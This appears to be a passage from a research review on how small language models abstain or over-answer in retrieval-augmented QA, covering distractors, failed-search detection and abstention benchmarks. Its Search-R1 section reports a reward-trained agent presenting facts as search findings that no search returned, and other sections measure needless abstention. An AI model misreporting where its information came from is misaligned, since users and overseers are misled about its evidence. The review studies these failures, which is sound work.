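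The choice of passages probably explains much of the remaining difference. Setiawan used passages that the datasets mark as gold. Pandey searched for the answer's text in a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia articles. That sample should include the article that answers a particular question only about 2% of the time, yet Pandey found a match for 76% of the questions. Some facts appear in many articles, but a lot of these matches are probably coincidences. For example, a passage that mentions a football final in 1934 would count as containing the answer to the Tarrow Bridge question. For more than half of the questions with a match, no matching passage reached the top 20 results of the dense search, which also suggests that many of the passages were off topic.

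Won, An and Lee (2026), in *Sieve and Sage*, use a stricter test, accepting a passage as evidence only if it contains the answer and a language model also judges that it supports a sentence stating that answer. Pandey acknowledges that some matches may be incidental, and reports that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed exact match by no more than one point. But dropping 15% would also change little if incidental matches were common throughout the set. In HotpotQA, a passage that contains the answer may also lack the other fact that the question depends on.

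Poor matches would also change what Pandey's error counts mean. Among the 7-billion-parameter model's failures with passages that contained the answer, 24% were abstentions and 61% were replies with no meaningful overlap with the passage. Pandey treats both as failures to use the text. But if the passage mentioned the answer only by chance, abstaining was correct and ignoring the passage was reasonable.

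Output format and scoring also affect the results. GRAB-RAG's required answer field encourages the short replies that exact match accepts, while Pandey's models answered in free text. When asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, one replied that it "was constructed between 1887 and 1889 for the 1889 World's Fair", which exact match counted as wrong because the reference answer is "1889". Accepting wordy and partly matching answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

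*The Powerless Noise* (Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the prompt format, instruction and reply limit can affect scores when the passage stays the same. The researchers gave several models the gold passage for questions from Natural Questions and accepted any reply that contained a reference answer. Their first setup copied an older experiment. It used plain text instead of the chat format on which the models had been tuned, asked for an answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), and cut every reply off after 15. Qwen2.5 7B scored 59.6% and Llama 3 8B only 14.6%. About three-quarters of Llama's outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores. With the chat format, a 100-token limit and a simpler instruction, Qwen scored 87.1% and Llama 87.0%.

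The simpler instruction did not mention abstaining. Another prompt asked for a short answer and told the model to reply "Unsure about answer" if it wasn't sure. Scores were lower with this prompt, at 76.1% for Qwen and 80.2% for Llama. Mazuryk and colleagues suspect that the option to abstain made the models decline questions they could have answered, although the two prompts also differ in other ways.

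In *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), six models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered between 78.5% and 84.1% of Natural Questions items correctly when given only the gold passage. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 82.6%, nearly twice its average in Rajapakse and de Rijke's test, which had harder questions and stricter scoring.

A small model can therefore usually find a simple answer in a single good passage if the prompt suits the model and the scoring allows for extra words. Pandey's 14.6% probably reflects loosely matched passages and strict scoring more than a limit on what small models can read. The high scores above do not cover questions that require combining several documents.

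### What makes a distractor harmful

Distractors lower a model's score more than unrelated text of similar length. Cuconasu and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B scored 56% when given only a gold passage, placed directly before the question. Adding four distractors in front of the gold passage lowered the score to 38%. With four random Wikipedia passages instead of the distractors, the model scored 52%, and with 14 it scored 59%, slightly higher than with the gold passage alone.

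This last result attracted attention because it suggested that adding irrelevant text to the input could help. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced it and traced it mainly to the output format. In the original setup, models given only the gold passage often had their answers cut off or replied that there was no answer, and these failures became less common as random passages were added. The benefit disappeared under the chat format and simpler instruction, where adding fourteen random passages lowered accuracy by less than three points for each of five models.

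Amiraz and colleagues go beyond the division into random and distracting passages by giving each passage a score. They show a model one passage that does not contain the answer, tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer is missing, and read off the probability that it will do so:

distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE"

A passage's score is one minus the probability the model gives to "NO-RESPONSE", so a probability of 0.1 gives a score of 0.9. This almost directly measures over-answering. However, it can't distinguish whether the model took its answer from the passage or ignored the instruction and answered from memory, so Amiraz and colleagues use it mainly to compare passages for the same question. They also filter out any passage that contains or implies the true answer.

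Distractors that ranked higher in the search were more distracting on average. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the first results more carefully, made the distractors in the top five even more distracting, because the distractors that a better search ranks highly are the ones that look most like answers. Cuconasu and colleagues had seen a hint of this with a retriever trained on near misses. Adding one distractor from that retriever lowered Llama 2's score from 56% to 41%, while adding one from Contriever lowered it to 43%.

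Amiraz and colleagues then added a single distractor to the gold passage. They called the distractor hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2.

| Accuracy on Natural Questions | Gold only | Gold plus weak distractor | Gold plus hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Falcon 3 3B | 78.5% | 74.1% | 67.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 80.9% | 75.5% | 69.4% |
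| Falcon 3 7B | 84.1% | 81.5% | 73.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Adding a hard distractor lowered these models' scores by 7 to 12 points, while a weak one lowered them by at most 5.4. The passages that cause a model to over-answer when shown alone are therefore also the ones that make it stop answering correctly when the gold passage is present.

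One question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network. The gold passage gives April 2005, while the distractor says that a new dubbed version began on the same channel on September 29, 2007. The distractor scored the maximum of 1.0 for all seven models tested, including one with 70 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 3B gave the 2007 date even when it was also given the gold passage. The distractor had the right programme and channel and the right kind of date, so only the word "first" in the question ruled it out.

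Distractors seem to mislead models more when they contain a plausible wrong answer than when they only share the question's topic. Amiraz and colleagues had a large model write four kinds of distractor. On average, passages that merely discussed a related topic were the least distracting, and passages that presented a wrong answer as uncertain were the most. One such passage says many people incorrectly believe that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon 3 3B named that film as the answer, although the gold passage named the right one. The plausible wrong answers in SQuAD 2.0 misled people and programs in a similar way.

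The gold passage's position also affects accuracy, at least in controlled tests. With 18 distractors, Llama 2 scored 38% when the gold passage stood next to the question, 23% when it came first in the list and farthest from the question, and 18% when it was in the middle. But these tests move one gold passage among weaker passages. According to *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), real search programs put both gold passages and highly distracting ones near the top. A favourable position then gives both kinds more influence on the answer, which greatly reduces the overall effect of position.

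The effect of adding more distractors depends on where the gold passage is. When it was next to the question, most of the drop came with the first distractor: Llama 2's score fell from 56% to 43% with one distractor and 38% with four, and was still 38% with eighteen. When the gold passage was farthest from the question, the score was 46% with one distractor, 27% with four and 23% with eighteen. These figures come from the setup that cut replies off after 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues reproduced them in that setup but reran only the random-passage experiment with better prompts, so the exact losses may not hold for newer models.

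More recently, Setiawan mixed distractors with gold passages to create the degraded evidence in GRAB-RAG. Under the baseline prompt, the share of exact-match answers fell only from 56.9% to 54.9%. Needless abstention was the larger problem. Under the explicit instruction to abstain, the models declined an average of 8.7% of the questions they had answered correctly from gold passages alone. The figure ranged from 3% for Llama on Natural Questions to 21% for Phi on HotpotQA.

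The models' overall answer rate hardly changed, however, so they must have started answering a similar number of questions they had previously declined. Some of these reversals may have occurred only because borderline decisions are unstable when the input changes. The test was also mild, since gold passages still filled three of the five places, whereas a real search often returns one gold passage among many distractors.

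## Tests of search tools and complete retrieval systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the passages and the model only had to read them. In a complete system, a search supplies the passages, and the model may write the query itself. A search agent is a language model that calls a search tool, reads the results and decides whether to search again. An ordinary search tool returns passages even when the collection lacks the answer, so the agent must work out from their content that a search has failed.

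### Deleting the answer from the collection

Chandradevan and colleagues gave seven frozen agents 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA. They ran each question once with the full collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once with a filter that removed the articles that answer the question, about 30 passages in all, and any other passage containing the answer's text. Lower-ranked passages replaced the removed ones, so the agents could not detect the removal from a shorter list of results.

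Most of the agents received five passages per search and could search up to eight times. They were instructed from the start to end with a short answer, or with "Final answer: unknown" if they could not answer.

On the unanswerable version of the questions, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 15.2% of Natural Questions items and 12.3% of HotpotQA items, and gave wrong answers on 79.0% and 84.3%. It answered about 4% correctly from memory. Across the agents, 65% of the wrong answers copied words from an irrelevant passage. For example, a model asked about the Tarrow Bridge might answer 1951 because a neighbouring bridge opened that year.

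With the intact collection, Qwen3-8B answered only 31.5% and 28.0% of the questions correctly. The passage with the answer ranked in the top 20 for every question, but the tool returned only five passages, so the model sometimes lacked the evidence in these runs too. For the intact collection, Chandradevan and colleagues report accuracy but not how often the model abstained. Their study therefore shows a great deal of over-answering but does not measure how well Qwen3-8B distinguishes good search results from bad ones.

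### Reporting the failed search to the model

The researchers then changed what the tool returned for unanswerable questions. Nothing in the tool's description warned the model that this could happen.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B abstains, Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B abstains, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| The usual five passages | 15.2% | 12.3% |
| The usual passages under a low-confidence warning | 20.6% | 16.0% |
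| The code "NULL_RESULT" | 83.3% | 96.0% |
| An empty list | 85.6% | 96.7% |
| The code and an explanation that the search found nothing reliable | 90.7% | 97.3% |
| The same, with a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" | 94.9% | 98.7% |

With the explanation, wrong answers fell to 7.4% and 2.3%. But most of the improvement seems to come from withholding the distractors. Qwen3-8B could decline to answer when it had nothing to copy from. An empty list with no explanation worked almost as well as the explanation, while a warning above the usual passages barely helped.

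The explanation raised the model's average number of searches on HotpotQA from 1.4 to 4.1. Suggesting "unknown" as an alternative brought the average back down to 1.7.

These figures are an upper limit on what a real system could achieve. Chandradevan and colleagues knew which questions were unanswerable and made the tool report failure on exactly those, so accuracy on answerable questions could not change. Even after the explanation, two much larger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, still abstained on fewer than 5% of the unanswerable questions, though they answered 39% of them correctly from memory.

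### Search-R1

Search-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to use search, with rewards for answers that exactly matched a reference. When Chandradevan and colleagues gave it the usual passages for unanswerable questions, it never abstained, and it was wrong on 94.2% of Natural Questions items and 97.0% of HotpotQA items. When they told it that the search had found nothing, it searched more often, and its abstention rate rose but stayed below 1%.

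In 72% of these wrong episodes, the model's written reasoning reported a finding that no search had returned. After four failed searches in a row, for example, the model wrote, "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius." Polonius is Laertes's father in *Hamlet*, so the model may have recalled this from training, but it presented the fact as a search result.

The theory of grading predicts this, because the training reward gave no credit for answering "unknown". With the intact collection, Search-R1 was also more accurate than Qwen3-8B, at 38.5% and 40.3%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it.

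However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the study did not include the original Qwen2.5-7B and Search-R1 used its own prompt instead of the other agents' prompt, which included instructions on when to write "unknown". The prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the message suggesting "unknown" raised Search-R1's abstention to only 5.1% and 4.0%.

### Why three studies found such different rates

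Three studies gave small models nothing but distractors and found very different rates of over-answering.

| Study | Failure to abstain | Form of the reply | Source of the distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setiawan (GRAB-RAG), explicit instruction | At most 1% | A required "answer" or "abstain" field comes first | Keyword and dense search combined |
| Rajapakse and de Rijke | 25% to 48% | Reasoning, then a tagged answer or "NO-RES" | Near the top of a search ranking |
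| Chandradevan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | About 80% wrong answers | Free text, then an answer or "unknown" on the last line | Keyword search of 21 million passages |

Some of the difference comes from scoring. Rajapakse and de Rijke's range of 25% to 48% includes badly formatted abstentions, which GRAB-RAG's software prevents. But formatting cannot explain why Qwen3-8B gave so many wrong answers.

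Two of these studies tested the wording of the instruction. In GRAB-RAG, the average answer rate was already only 6%, and an explicit rule about abstaining lowered it further. Chandradevan and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent to answer "unknown" rather than guess when the results lacked evidence, but Qwen3-8B's abstention rate rose by only about 5 percentage points on each question set. All three prompts already allowed the model to abstain, so the lack of that option can't be why models answered without sufficient evidence.

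The required decision field could matter much more, because it makes the model consider the evidence first, but this is conjecture. A large effect is plausible because adding one line offering "I abstain" greatly raised abstention in Moon's closed-book experiment. None of the three studies tested the same model on the same passages with and without the field.

Differences between models have been only partly tested. Under GRAB-RAG's baseline prompt, answer rates on Natural Questions ranged from 0% for Qwen2.5-7B to 27% for Phi-4-mini, and Rajapakse and de Rijke's four models differed by 23 points. Both ranges are much smaller than the gap between GRAB-RAG and the deleted-article study. A Qwen model was the most cautious in both groups of models. But Qwen3-8B is a later model with different tuning, and it might have done worse than Qwen2.5-7B on GRAB-RAG's passages.

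The choice of search program is also untested as an explanation. A collection of 21 million passages may contain more passages that come close to answering a question without doing so. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* provides indirect evidence against a large effect of the document source. When the researchers switched six larger models between four sources, average abstention on unanswerable questions stayed between 46.5% and 50.2%. But those questions had no answer anywhere, so changing the source could not change whether the collection contained the answer.

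Models seem to reject text much more easily when it is plainly off topic. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), one irrelevant paragraph before the question made Llama-3.1-8B abstain on 80.6% of questions and Qwen-2.5-3B on 99.8%. The models seemed to treat the task as a reading test whose passage lacked the answer. The relevance of the distractors may help explain Qwen3-8B's errors, since they came from searches on the question's topic, but GRAB-RAG's distractors also came from such searches.

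Repeated searching can't explain much of the gap. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.18 searches per question on Natural Questions and 1.38 on HotpotQA, so it usually read one set of passages, as in ordinary RAG. But it wrote its own queries and received the passages as tool output, and either might have made it rely on them more. An experiment could separate these causes by giving Qwen3-8B its own search results again as ordinary text, with and without the decision field.

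### Detecting a failed search from its scores

A tool can report a failure only if something detects it. Many RAG systems keep a passage only if its similarity score exceeds a fixed threshold. Similarity reflects only the topic, so for a question about when the Tarrow Bridge opened, a passage about the start of construction might score 0.85, the same as the passage that gives the opening date.

Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *The Magnitude Mirage*, tested this rule with 11 search programs on 28 datasets. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful search has a higher top score than a randomly chosen failed one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On BRIGHT, a benchmark where finding the right document takes reasoning as well as topic matching, AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.61 for every program.

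The pattern of scores is more informative. When a search finds the right document, that document often stands out from the rest, with scores such as 0.85, 0.70 and 0.68. A failed search may return several near misses at 0.85, 0.84 and 0.84. A simple measure of this is the gap between the first score and the k-th:

gap = s₁ − sₖ

Replacing the top score with the gap raised AUROC on BRIGHT to about 0.60 to 0.65. The improvement is modest but takes no extra computation, because the search has already produced the scores. Holdcroft and colleagues count a search as successful if it returns at least one relevant document, but one document may not be enough to answer a question that combines several facts.

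They also measured the effect on answers from Qwen3.6-27B, which is above the size limit for a small model. It answered 63.5% of the BRIGHT questions correctly when it answered all of them, and 68.8% when it answered only the half with the largest gaps. Out of 1,000 questions, this policy would avoid about 209 wrong answers and lose about 291 correct ones. Choosing half the questions at random would avoid about 183 wrong answers and lose about 318 correct ones, so using the gap helps but still causes many false abstentions.

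### Using another model to check the passages

Chandradevan and colleagues compared several working detectors in the deleted-article test. One was a predictor that used 14 statistics of the search scores. Another was a reranker that compared the question with each passage directly, and the tool reported failure if even the best passage scored too low. They also prompted Qwen3-8B to judge the passages and reject any that were merely on the same topic as the question. The tool dropped the rejected passages and reported failure if none remained.

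The table gives results for Qwen3-8B as the agent, with Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second. A false alarm is a failure reported when the question is answerable.

| Detector | Detects an unanswerable question | False alarm | Agent abstains on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 15.2% / 12.3% |
| Score-based predictor | 16.0% / 37.0% | 5.4% / 7.0% | 25.7% / 25.7% |
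| Reranker, strict limit on false alarms | 25.7% / 39.3% | 4.3% / 6.0% | 29.2% / 32.0% |
| Reranker, looser limit | 46.3% / 61.0% | 8.2% / 11.3% | 45.1% / 45.0% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 61.1% / 71.0% | 28.4% / 34.3% | 53.7% / 57.0% |

The judge detected the most failures, but it also raised far more false alarms. If each episode without an alarm counts as a decision to answer, the judge has a d′ of about 0.85 on Natural Questions and 0.96 on HotpotQA, compared with 1.30 and 1.49 for the reranker with the looser limit. By this measure, the reranker distinguishes the two kinds of question better, and the judge detects more failures mainly because it raises alarms more often.

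The false-alarm rates probably overstate the harm. A question counts as answerable if the collection contains the answer, even if a particular search missed it, so some "false" alarms correctly identified a failed search. Although the judge's false-alarm rates were 28% and 34%, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on answerable questions fell by only about one point on each set. Accuracy fell more for some other agents. With the same judge, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 32% to 24%.

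A more capable judge can also be too strict. In *Twin Worlds*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, a large model, with a check based on Joren and colleagues' idea of sufficient context. On a test where the documents did not support a reliable answer, the check raised abstention from 5% to 71%. But it also lowered accuracy from 93% to 78% on HotpotQA, where the system abstained on 14% of questions, and from 91% to 45% on MIRAGE, a collection of general questions, where it abstained on 50%.

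Nguyen and colleagues propose a different check, in which they replace the names and dates in the question and passages with invented ones, ask again, and see whether the answer changes to match. If a passage now says that the bridge opened in a different year, a model that relies on the passage should give that year. With GPT-5.1, the method abstained on 70% of the unsupported questions and kept accuracy on HotpotQA and MIRAGE above 90%. It requires several extra runs per question, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on a small model.

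A judge may also do better if it first names what is missing. Jain and Garimella (2026), in *Knowing What's Missing*, have a model suggest several pieces of missing information, find what the suggestions have in common, and check the text again to confirm the gap. For the Tarrow Bridge, the missing item would be the opening year. The method judged more accurately than established methods on factual questions and questions that combine several facts. A search agent could also use the named gap to decide what to look for next.

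### Sieve and Sage

Won and colleagues use a classifier, the Sieve, and a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, the Sage, which has about 54 times as many parameters as the Sieve. The Sieve reads the question and all the documents, and stops the process if it finds good evidence mixed with contradictory or misleading evidence. Otherwise, the Sage answers or abstains.

The Sieve is therefore unlikely to catch an ordinary failed search, because Won and colleagues trained it to distinguish answerable sets from conflicting ones and left missing evidence to the Sage. When they trained a single classifier to separate all three, its internal representations of them overlapped much more.

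On MedQA, a set of medical questions, the system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 from another model trained to abstain. It also answered a smaller share of the answerable questions (86.2%, down from 91.4%), and its accuracy on those answers was lower (46.0%, down from 50.9%). With 116 answerable questions, that means about 46 correct answers instead of 54. The system avoided 179 wrong answers and lost only 8 correct ones on a test where abstaining was right for 76% of the questions. If users mostly asked answerable questions, it would avoid fewer errors and lose more correct answers.

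The system can also give a better response than "unknown" when the reason it stopped is known. It can search again if evidence is missing, or remove one document at a time and recheck the rest if the evidence conflicts. Removing documents this way raised accuracy from 25% to 87% on 113 questions that the Sieve had flagged in one dataset. However, Won and colleagues constructed the conflicting documents themselves, and natural contradictions may be harder to isolate.

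### Documents that indicate a question has no answer

A failed search rarely returns a document stating that the answer is unavailable. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* examines how such statements affect abstention, using 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions concern unknown facts, rest on false assumptions, or leave out necessary details. One of them, "What is the capital of Georgia?", doesn't specify whether Georgia is the country or the US state.

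Search improved accuracy on answerable questions but reduced abstention on unanswerable ones. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 43.3% to 64.2%, while abstention fell from 53.5% to 49.1%. Abstention fell much more for Hermes3-3B, from 60.8% to 27.5%, while its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 54.2%.

The researchers then had a model classify the retrieved documents. Positive documents seemed to support an answer, which is misleading when no answer exists, while negative ones indicated that the question was unanswerable. Six models, all apparently larger than 10 billion parameters or of undisclosed size, abstained 16% to 20% of the time when the relevant evidence was all positive, 72% to 84% when it was mixed but mostly negative, and 89% to 99% when it was all negative.

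These groups contain different questions, so the documents may not have caused the whole difference. For example, many pages describe a famous unsolved problem as unsolved, and a model may have learned that in training. In a direct test, adding ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection had a much smaller effect, raising average abstention from 50.2% to 53.8%. The researchers suggest that the search ranked these documents too low or mixed them with too many positive ones. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that searches naturally returned for unanswerable questions were negative.

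### A small system for questions about Harry Potter

Mohammadian and Nemati tested a question-answering system modest enough to build at home in *Structural Limits of Guardrail Optimization in Resource-Constrained RAG* (online August 2026). The system answers questions about the seven Harry Potter novels and runs on a computer with about 10 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor. It uses a similarity threshold to decide whether to pass a question to the language model, Qwen2.5 with either 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters.

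The test used 100 questions about the novels, 50 general-knowledge questions, and 25 about matters such as the films and their actors, which the novels cannot answer. Loosening the threshold raised the share of questions about the novels that passed from 38% to 82%, but lowered the share of other questions that were blocked from 94.7% to 65.3%. The loosest setting blocked 86% of the general-knowledge questions but only 24% of the film-related ones. A question about who played a character resembles the text of the novels even though no passage answers it.

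| At the loosest threshold | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Novel questions answered | 81% | 66% |
| Novel questions answered correctly | 17% | 6% |
| Film-related questions answered | 64% | 35% |

The larger model over-answered less, but it also abstained more on questions that the novels could answer. Among questions that passed the threshold, d′ is about 1.25 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger. With 25 film-related questions, the difference is too uncertain to rank the models, but there is no sign that the larger one judged the evidence better. A stricter instruction to rely on the retrieved text had little effect on the smaller model, whose own refusals of film-related questions rose from 12% to about 15%.

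Most answers to the questions about novels were wrong too. Mohammadian and Nemati count these questions as answerable because the books contain the answers, even when the search missed the right page. They did not check whether the retrieved text contained each answer, so they can't distinguish reading errors from cases where a model answered without the evidence after a failed search.

### How often real questions lack an answer

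None of these studies examines a working system with its own users. Natural Questions contains real search queries, but Chandradevan and colleagues created the gaps in the collection by deleting articles. Won and colleagues simulated conflicting documents, and *Over-Searching* took its unanswerable questions from existing benchmarks. Users of a working system may ask about a policy that has changed or a file that nobody added to the collection.

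Whether a detector is worth using depends largely on the share of questions that are unanswerable. On Natural Questions, the reranker with the looser limit caught 46.3% of unanswerable questions and raised false alarms on 8.2% of answerable ones. If half of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, it would raise about 232 correct alarms and 41 false ones. If only a tenth were unanswerable, it would raise about 46 correct alarms and 74 false ones. Holdcroft and colleagues recommend setting the threshold on a separate set of questions. That set would need to contain roughly the same proportion of unanswerable questions as users ask.

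## Comparisons across model sizes, families and tuning methods

If small models answer without sufficient evidence because of their size, a developer could fix the problem by choosing a larger one. Researchers can test the effect of size by giving models of different sizes from one family the same passages and prompt. They can test the effect of tuning by comparing copies of a model saved before and after each stage of training. Two large benchmark studies disagree about whether size matters, mainly because they define a successful abstention differently.

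### RefusalBench and its six defects

Muhamed and colleagues tested small models on the single-passage part of RefusalBench. They started with 100 Natural Questions items that all their large models could answer from a Wikipedia passage. Language models then edited the question or the passage to introduce one of six defects.

| Defect | What it would look like for the Tarrow Bridge |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks when "the bridge" opened, and the passage describes two bridges. |
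| Contradiction | One sentence gives 1934 and another gives 1943. |
| Missing information | The passage gives no opening date. |
| False premise | The question asks why the bridge's railway closed, but the bridge never had one. |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for average daily traffic, and the passage gives the traffic on two days. |
| Request for an opinion | The question asks whether the bridge is beautiful, and the passage gives its dimensions. |

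Each defect comes in three intensities. At low intensity, the text still determines the answer, so the model should give it. In one example, the question is who helped, and the model is given the headline "Pilot helps dog bite victim" and a passage explaining that the pilot gave a jogger first aid. At medium and high intensity, the model should decline to answer. In one medium-intensity example, the question is "What colour is the seal?" and the passage mentions both a grey harbour seal and a red wax seal. The finished set has 536 answerable items and 1,064 unanswerable ones.

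The prompt lists a code for each defect and one for any other problem, and instructs the model to reply with only a code if it can't answer. Answer accuracy is the share of answerable items that the model answers well, according to a judge model. Refusal accuracy is the share of unanswerable items on which the model both declines and names the right defect.

| Model family | Answer accuracy | Refusal accuracy |
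|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5B to 72B | Jumps from 13.0% at 4B to 56.1% at 7B | Below 17% at every size |
| OLMo 2, 1B to 32B | Peaks at 52.4% at 7B | Rises from 5.1% at 1B to 19.3% at 32B |
| Llama 3.1, 8B and 70B | Slightly lower at 70B | 3.1 times as high at 70B |

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that answering and refusing scale independently. This seems right for their two scores, but a refusal accuracy of 5.1% does not mean the model answered the other 94.9% of unanswerable items.

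### Why refusal accuracy understates abstention

Models with the same refusal accuracy can abstain at very different rates. The large models GPT-4o and o4-mini both scored 52%, but GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the unanswerable items, while o4-mini answered 21.5%. GPT-4o lost most of its refusal points by declining with the wrong code. It also declined 63% of the answerable items.

Some defects are especially hard to identify. When the passage had the wrong level of detail, the nine large models declined to answer 94% of the time on average but chose the right code only 8% of the time. They usually reported missing information instead, which many readers would consider a fair description.

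The low refusal accuracy of the Qwen 1.5 and OLMo 2 models could come from over-answering, from refusing with the wrong code, or from both. A model that replied "information missing" to every item would never over-answer, but its refusal accuracy would be only 17%, because that code is correct for 184 of the 1,064 unanswerable items. No Qwen 1.5 model reached 17%, and the best OLMo 2 model barely passed it. Muhamed and colleagues report how often the nine large models answered unanswerable items, but not how often the small models did.

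The jump in Qwen's answer accuracy between 4B and 7B is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Amiraz and colleagues found that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters usually find a simple answer in a single good passage, so the 4B model's score of 13% suggests that it struggled with the prompt, which defines seven codes and ranks six of them in case several apply. The model may have returned codes instead of answers for answerable items, or given replies that the judge could not mark as correct.

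### Plain abstention changes little with size

Kirichenko and colleagues used a looser test in AbstentionBench. A reply counts as an abstention if it expresses real doubt or asks for clarification, even if it does not name a defect. The table gives averages over the benchmark's datasets.

| Model | Abstains when it should | Correct when it should answer |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 54% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 63% | 69% |
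| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 75% |

Llama 3.1 8B abstained about as often as Llama 3.1 405B. On most datasets, the models abstained almost only on questions that called for it, so Llama 8B did not reach its 66% by declining everything.

RefusalBench and AbstentionBench both tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The larger model had three times the refusal accuracy on RefusalBench but did no better on AbstentionBench. The simplest explanation is that larger models are better at identifying what is wrong with the evidence but no more likely to abstain.

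RefusalBench explicitly gives models the option to abstain, whereas the standard AbstentionBench test does not. AbstentionBench also includes questions about moral dilemmas, future events and unsolved scientific problems, along with a few datasets that resemble document search, such as SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. Averaging over all of these could hide an effect of model size on document questions. AbstentionBench's judge is wrong about 12% of the time, and if those errors are random, they would shrink a true gap of ten percentage points between two models to less than eight.

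### Whether instruction tuning is the cause

Instruction tuning usually has at least two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate example responses. In preference tuning, they train it on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely, often using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Some developers then add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics.

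Kirichenko and colleagues tested the base (untuned) versions of Llama 3.1 and copies saved after each stage of Tülu 3, an open tuning recipe. They also tested the versions that Meta, Llama's developer, tuned.

| Abstains when it should | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| Tülu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
| Tülu 3, after preference tuning | 53% | 67% |
| Tülu 3, after reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% |
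| Meta's own instruction-tuned version | 66% | 64% |

Models tuned with either recipe abstained more than their base models, so instruction tuning does not reduce abstention in general. The size of the increase depends on the recipe. At 8B, Meta's version abstained 15 points more often than the finished Tülu version of the same base model. The comparison may also favor Tülu, because its tuning data included the training portion of CoCoNot, one of the collections in AbstentionBench.

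Questions whose context lacked a key detail were an exception to the average. On these questions, Tülu tuning made the models abstain less, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the tuning data contained few such questions. This fits the prediction that training a model only on answers removes its tendency to abstain. The exception matters for RAG because these questions are the closest in AbstentionBench to a failed search.

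The table also shows that the effect of size depends on the tuning method. With Tülu tuning, the 70B model abstained 14 or 15 points more often than the 8B model after every stage. With Meta's tuning, the 8B model abstained 2 points more often than the 70B model. Supervised fine-tuning raised abstention by 8 points at 70B and did not change it at 8B. Kang and colleagues' "blind guess" account is one possible explanation, since more of the example answers would have been unfamiliar to the smaller model, but the Tülu comparison does not test it directly.

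### Base models that seem better at using documents

An older experiment appears to count against instruction tuning. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model received between one and ten retrieved documents and was told to extract the answer, or to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained it. The table shows accuracy with five documents on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

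| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61% | 46% | 18% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 16% | 34% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| Falcon 7B | 46% | 38% | not tested |

The base models' higher accuracy is weak evidence that tuning makes models over-answer. The accuracy score counts every "NO-RES" as a miss, even when the documents lack the answer and the model has followed its instructions. A base model that ignores the instruction and answers from memory can score a point in that case, so some of the base models' lead may come from over-answering more often than the tuned models.

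Prompt format also had a large effect. With plain-text prompts, the tuned Llama 3 rose from 16% with five documents to 52% with eight, while the base model rose only from 59% to 65%. The three extra documents are unlikely to have added that much evidence, so the tuned model was probably responding to something else in the prompt.

Reply length may also have mattered on Natural Questions, where Cuconasu and colleagues cut replies off after 15 tokens. In one example, the tuned Llama 2's reply began with "Based on the provided documents, the answer is", which would use up most of that limit. But the short limit can't explain the whole difference, because the base models were still ahead in every comparison when the limit was 200 tokens and the models were told to give proof from the documents.

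### Supervised tuning compared with preference tuning

Muhamed and colleagues compared OLMo 2 after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after DPO, at four sizes. The table shows how many percentage points each score changed.

| Change with DPO | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal accuracy | −4.0 | +11.6 | +2.9 | +0.9 |
| Answer accuracy | +10.4 | −4.0 | +16.2 | +18.1 |

The paper describes the gain in refusal accuracy as consistent across sizes, but its chart shows a loss for the 1B model. The reported average gain of 2.8 points is also correct only if the 1B model's accuracy fell. Most of that average comes from the 7B model, whose refusal accuracy more than tripled.

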